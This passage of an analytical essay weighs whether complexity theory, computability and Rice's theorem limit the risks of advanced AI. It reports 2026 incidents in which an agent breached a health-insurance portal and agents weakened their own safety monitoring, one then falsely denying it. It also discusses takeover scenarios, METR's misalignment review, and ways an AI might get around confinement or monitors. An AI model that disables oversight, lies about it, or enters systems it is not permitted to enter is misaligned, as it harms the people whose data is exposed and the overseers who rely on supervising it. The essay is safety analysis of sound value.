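The essay accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but disputes nearly all of them.

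The opening premise relies on worst cases. Many tasks are NP-hard only if every possible input requires the best answer, and programs can find excellent routes through nearly two million cities without meeting that requirement. An agent can also change the task. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Self-driving cars can measure distances with lasers, which would only distract a human driver.

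Step 3 does not account for differences in speed. Complexity classes describe how the amount of work grows with input size. By design, they leave out how long each step takes, so two agents can face the same growth and still perform very differently. The essay argues that better code, specialised chips and more hardware could let an AI handle inputs several times as large as those its rivals can handle.

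How much extra speed helps depends on the task. Suppose one agent computes a million times as fast as another. In the same time, it can handle inputs 1,000 times as long if the work grows as n², and 100 times as long if it grows as n³. But if the work doubles with each extra symbol, it can handle only about 20 more symbols. The objection is therefore a good one for tasks that are tractable, or become so once an approximate answer will do, but a weak one for tasks that really require exponential time.

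Step 4 assumes that small advantages bring small rewards. Chess is a counterexample, because slightly better moves add up to an almost certain win. According to the essay, Magnus Carlsen's best rating was about 2882, while the program Komodo had a rating of about 3358 in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

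Brains are another counterexample. A human has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 113 times as many as a cat, which has about 760 million. The essay argues that returns diminished throughout this range, since animals with twice as many neurons rarely seem twice as clever. Yet people reached the Moon and drove many other species to extinction. The comparison is loose, because neuron counts are a poor measure of intelligence and people also owe much of their power to language and culture. But it shows that enormous consequences are possible even when returns diminish.

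Advantages can also accumulate over time, and step 5 leaves this out. For example, an agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will succeed 90% of the time.

Finally, step 7 understates how much the number of AIs matters. Training a person to play the board game Go at a world-class level takes more than 15 years, whereas anyone with a Go program's files can copy it to another computer. Billions of copies of an AI that equalled human ability would change the world, even if no AI ever exceeded that ability.

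Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. If this growth continued for a decade, developers could run about ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today. They do not predict that it will continue, but they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast, human-level systems would together perform only at human level.

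These objections show that complexity theory does not make the consequences of AI small, but not that the consequences will be large. As the essay concedes, little follows from complexity classes either way, and anyone deriving a limit would have to work out in detail how computing power affects performance on real tasks, and how that performance affects the economy or a war.

### What an AI would have to be better at

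The outcome of a contest depends on how good an agent is compared with its opponents. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson, who writes that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works. The robots would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might speed up a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

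There is no reason to think that human heuristics are the best possible. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson credits people's success in mathematics to a billion years of evolution and to the much faster evolution of mathematical ideas over the last few thousand years. If a few thousand years of shared ideas added so much, a system that learns from all those ideas and tests new ones quickly might add more.

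In his 2011 essay, Aaronson described two ways that people might have heuristics no computer can match. People might be uniquely good at tasks such as painting or writing poetry, whose difficulty has nothing to do with NP-hardness. In that case, no fast program could even recognise great poetry. Or people might be better at search problems with "higher-level structure", such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem or designing faster algorithms. The mathematical proofs that AI found in 2026 count heavily against this second possibility. The first is still open, but being worse at poetry would not obviously make a machine less dangerous.

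### Hard problems as a cage

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that fears about superintelligence depend on a word with no technical meaning. Nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" or calculate what it can achieve, whereas NP-hardness is exactly defined and applies to every solver, however clever. Cryptographers already use hard problems to keep attackers out, and the essay suggests that engineers could use them to confine AI. Even if they do not, it argues, natural problems are so often hard that an AI would find itself boxed in anyway, "just as we find ourselves".

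That comparison with people weakens the argument, because people are subject to the same limits and have still built hydrogen bombs and engineered viruses. Limits that allow everything humans have ever done do not rule out a great deal of harm.

The analogy with cryptography is also weaker than it looks. A good cipher is hard to break for nearly every key, whereas most natural problems are hard only in the worst case. Attackers also rarely need to break the cipher. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked: intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapping fibre-optic cables, and obtaining keys by legal order or by hacking. None of these methods required a faster way to factor large numbers. An AI confined by computationally hard problems would presumably look for similar ways around them.

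Pebblebed's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The essay objects to halting AI research or nationalising the industry on the basis of thought experiments about undefined powers, and asking for better evidence before taking such steps is reasonable. But the vagueness of "intelligence" weakens reassurances as much as warnings, since nobody can prove that an AI's intelligence will stay below a dangerous level either.

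### What would limit a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, discuss systems that would outperform large organisations of human experts at almost everything. They stress that even these would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list six kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
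| Real time | Experiments that a computer cannot simulate accurately take as long as they take |
| Handling matter | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance | Observations are incomplete and measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity theory | Some problems have no fast general method, though approximate solutions often work well |
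| Logic | No program solves the halting problem, and some truths have no proof in a given system |

Genewein and colleagues add that it is not easy to predict from such a list whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a human brain. They also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts the combined intelligence of many systems.

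Some of these limits are too loose to hold AI to human level, and the physical limits are an example. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer running on 20 watts, like a brain, could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Even if each passed on 100 signals a second, which is a generous estimate, the physical limit would allow the computer to erase about 700,000 bits for every signal. Today's chips are nowhere near this limit.

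The time that physical processes take probably matters more. A superintelligence could design a new drug in an hour and still have to wait months to find out what the drug does in the body. Such delays would slow any plan that depends on new physical technology and give people some time to notice and respond. They would do much less to slow harm through computers and networks that already exist.

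Research may also get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. This is better evidence of diminishing returns than an analogy with chemistry. But if AI could do the researchers' work, a company might multiply its research staff by 20 within hours or weeks by adding computers, though the new researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

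Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's colleagues, suggests a further obstacle, similar to the claims about human insight, which is that AI systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. For instance, a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The new construction in the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that this barrier is not absolute, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues add that even if the barrier held back each system, large groups of systems might still greatly outperform human organisations.

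### Faster progress without an explosion

Ord gives sceptics of an intelligence explosion some support. A common model assumes that an AI's ability A improves at the rate kAʳ, where k is a constant. Growth is slower than exponential if r is less than 1, but A becomes infinite after a finite time if r is greater than 1. Nobody expects real ability to become infinite, but some researchers think this model could fit well for a while.

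Ord argues that the model leaves out how long it takes each AI to produce the next. Ability could grow without limit in a finite time only if this interval shrank towards zero, which it probably cannot do. Designing better training takes months, for example, and replacing the machines that make computer chips takes decades. Limits on hardware, algorithms or training data could also cause progress to level off well before it reached the limits of intelligence.

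But much of the danger does not depend on an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Ord expects this would speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than the research and public debate needed to deal with them. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. And a company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead. All of this could happen below whatever ceiling complexity theory or physics imposes.

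### Landgrebe and Smith's case for AI without fear

The argument that AI would be safe if it had only part of human cognition doesn't require AI's abilities to be limited in general. A machine might far exceed people at mathematics and programming but still lack something it would need to endanger them.

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss as hyperbole the idea that evil, hyperintelligent AI systems will "switch off" mankind. They base this on their argument about complex systems. If no machine can have general intelligence, even the best language model will be unable to respond adequately to situations it has not been prepared for.

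This argument has some force against the scenario they describe. A machine that tried to take control of the world would face billions of people who could change their plans, form alliances and disconnect equipment. No training data would cover such a conflict. If machines could not cope with anything new, it would probably lose.

The claim that machines cannot cope with anything new is much stronger than the evidence supports, since they have succeeded at unfamiliar games. A takeover by one machine is also only one kind of catastrophe. People could use an AI to attack a power grid or design a pathogen, and they would supply whatever judgement the machine lacked. Landgrebe and Smith write that language models are very effective in software engineering if someone carefully reviews their output. The models would also be very effective for a criminal group that carefully reviewed the code for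 an attack.

Their paper also gives an example of a system whose limits cause damage. They argue that AI-generated code often fails to account for the wider system it runs in, which leads to outages when companies use it, and they cite the outages at Amazon in March 2026. A machine that could not cope with new situations would be safe only if nobody put it in charge of anything important.

### Two incidents in 2026

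If computers can never have some human ability, then today's AI systems lack it too. Any harm these systems cause therefore does not require that ability.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

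In October OpenAI described two other cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, and neither should be treated as a small version of one. A system might manage a single breach and still be unable to carry out a long campaign against people trying to stop it. But the incidents show that an AI does not need a human-like mind to enter a system it should not enter, or to make itself harder to supervise. If it exposes someone's medical records, the harm to that person is much the same whether it was pursuing a plan or was merely too persistent.

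The harm such behaviour could cause depends largely on circumstances outside the machine, such as what the agent can access, how many copies are running and how quickly people notice. None of these depends on whether human thought is computable.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Limited ability does make current AI safer. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training made them safe.

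This supports part of Landgrebe and Smith's position, because it means that limits on what AI can do are currently an important protection. But METR was describing particular models at a particular time and did not find a permanent limit. It was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

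If capabilities grow, the main reason for METR's judgement will disappear, and limiting the risks will depend more on safeguards and training. There may be little time to improve these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

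A permanent limit could keep the risk low only if it stopped AI near its present level, or at least before the level at which METR would change its mind about the risk. None of the arguments about computability, complexity or models puts a limit there. Lucas's argument, for example, would allow a machine to prove any particular theorem people can prove, and Landgrebe and Smith do not specify how good a partial model can become.

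### Rice's theorem and the limits of checking

Some of the same mathematics makes AI harder to control. No general method can determine with certainty, for every program, whether it would ever do harm. Such a method would make a capable AI much less worrying.

Suppose a program S could determine, for every program, whether it would ever print the command "delete everything". We could then use S to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we would write a new program that runs p on x without printing anything, and then prints the command. The new program prints the command exactly when p halts on x, so S's output for the new program would tell us whether p halts. Since no program can determine this for every p and x, S cannot exist.

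In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a general version of this result. It covers every property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others do not. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or what a program does within a fixed number of steps on a given input. One can find out the latter by running the program.

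Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey this theorem and many others, and conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. Their conclusion is correct for a method that must work on every program, but too strong as a claim about each individual system.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies similar reasoning to general intelligence. Majumdar defines AGI by how a system would perform across a range of tasks, which makes it a property of behaviour. No program can therefore certify every AGI without also certifying some systems that are not AGIs. Majumdar concludes that an AI could not improve itself by a method that relied on certifying its own general intelligence.

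However, an AI or its developers could improve a system without such a certificate. They could make a change, test the result and keep it if the scores went up, much as they do now. They would sometimes be wrong, but the system could still improve.

Worst cases may hardly matter for making AI capable, because a capable system only has to succeed often enough. They matter more for safety, which Brcic and Yampolskiy describe as a search for guarantees that hold in the worst case, against an ideal adversary. A model that has a billion conversations a day and behaves well in 99.9999% of them would still misbehave in a thousand. Undecidability and NP-hardness are mostly results about worst cases, so they are often a greater obstacle to proving that a system is safe than to building a dangerous one.

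In their argument about data, Landgrebe and Smith hold that good results on a fixed test guarantee nothing once the world changes. If they are right, this also applies to safety tests. Anyone who accepts their argument has reason to doubt that AI will become generally intelligent, and also to distrust the tests that are supposed to show it is safe to use.

### How engineers can still verify particular systems

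Rice's theorem rules out a single method for checking the behavior of all programs, but people can still prove things about individual programs. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "delete everything". In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Its designers wrote it with the proof in mind.

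A checker can also be useful without deciding every case. It could approve only the programs it proves safe and reject the rest. Rice's theorem implies that such a checker would reject some safe programs, but this may be acceptable. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use verified programming to repair critical parts of themselves with less risk of introducing faults.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass of a neural network with fixed weights, because the network performs a fixed number of calculations and has only finitely many possible digital inputs. One could in principle check every input, but there are far too many to do so in practice. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard, although they did verify several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each of those networks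 had 300 hidden units, whereas a large language model has billions of weights. An agent that can also run programs and store files is even harder to check, because its behaviour over an unlimited time can depend on programs that nobody has checked.

Engineers may therefore do better to verify a small component that checks the AI's actions before they take effect. For example, if an AI controls a pump that gives patients a drug, a short program could block every dose above a set maximum. Engineers could prove that this program works without understanding how the AI chooses the doses. They would also have to verify that the AI could not change or bypass the program.

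AI may make such proofs much easier to produce. A computer can check a proof about software even if it is millions of lines long, whether or not anyone trusts the system that wrote it. Stating what the proof should establish may be harder. A maximum dose is easy to write down, but nobody has an exact definition of deceiving a user or of causing serious harm.
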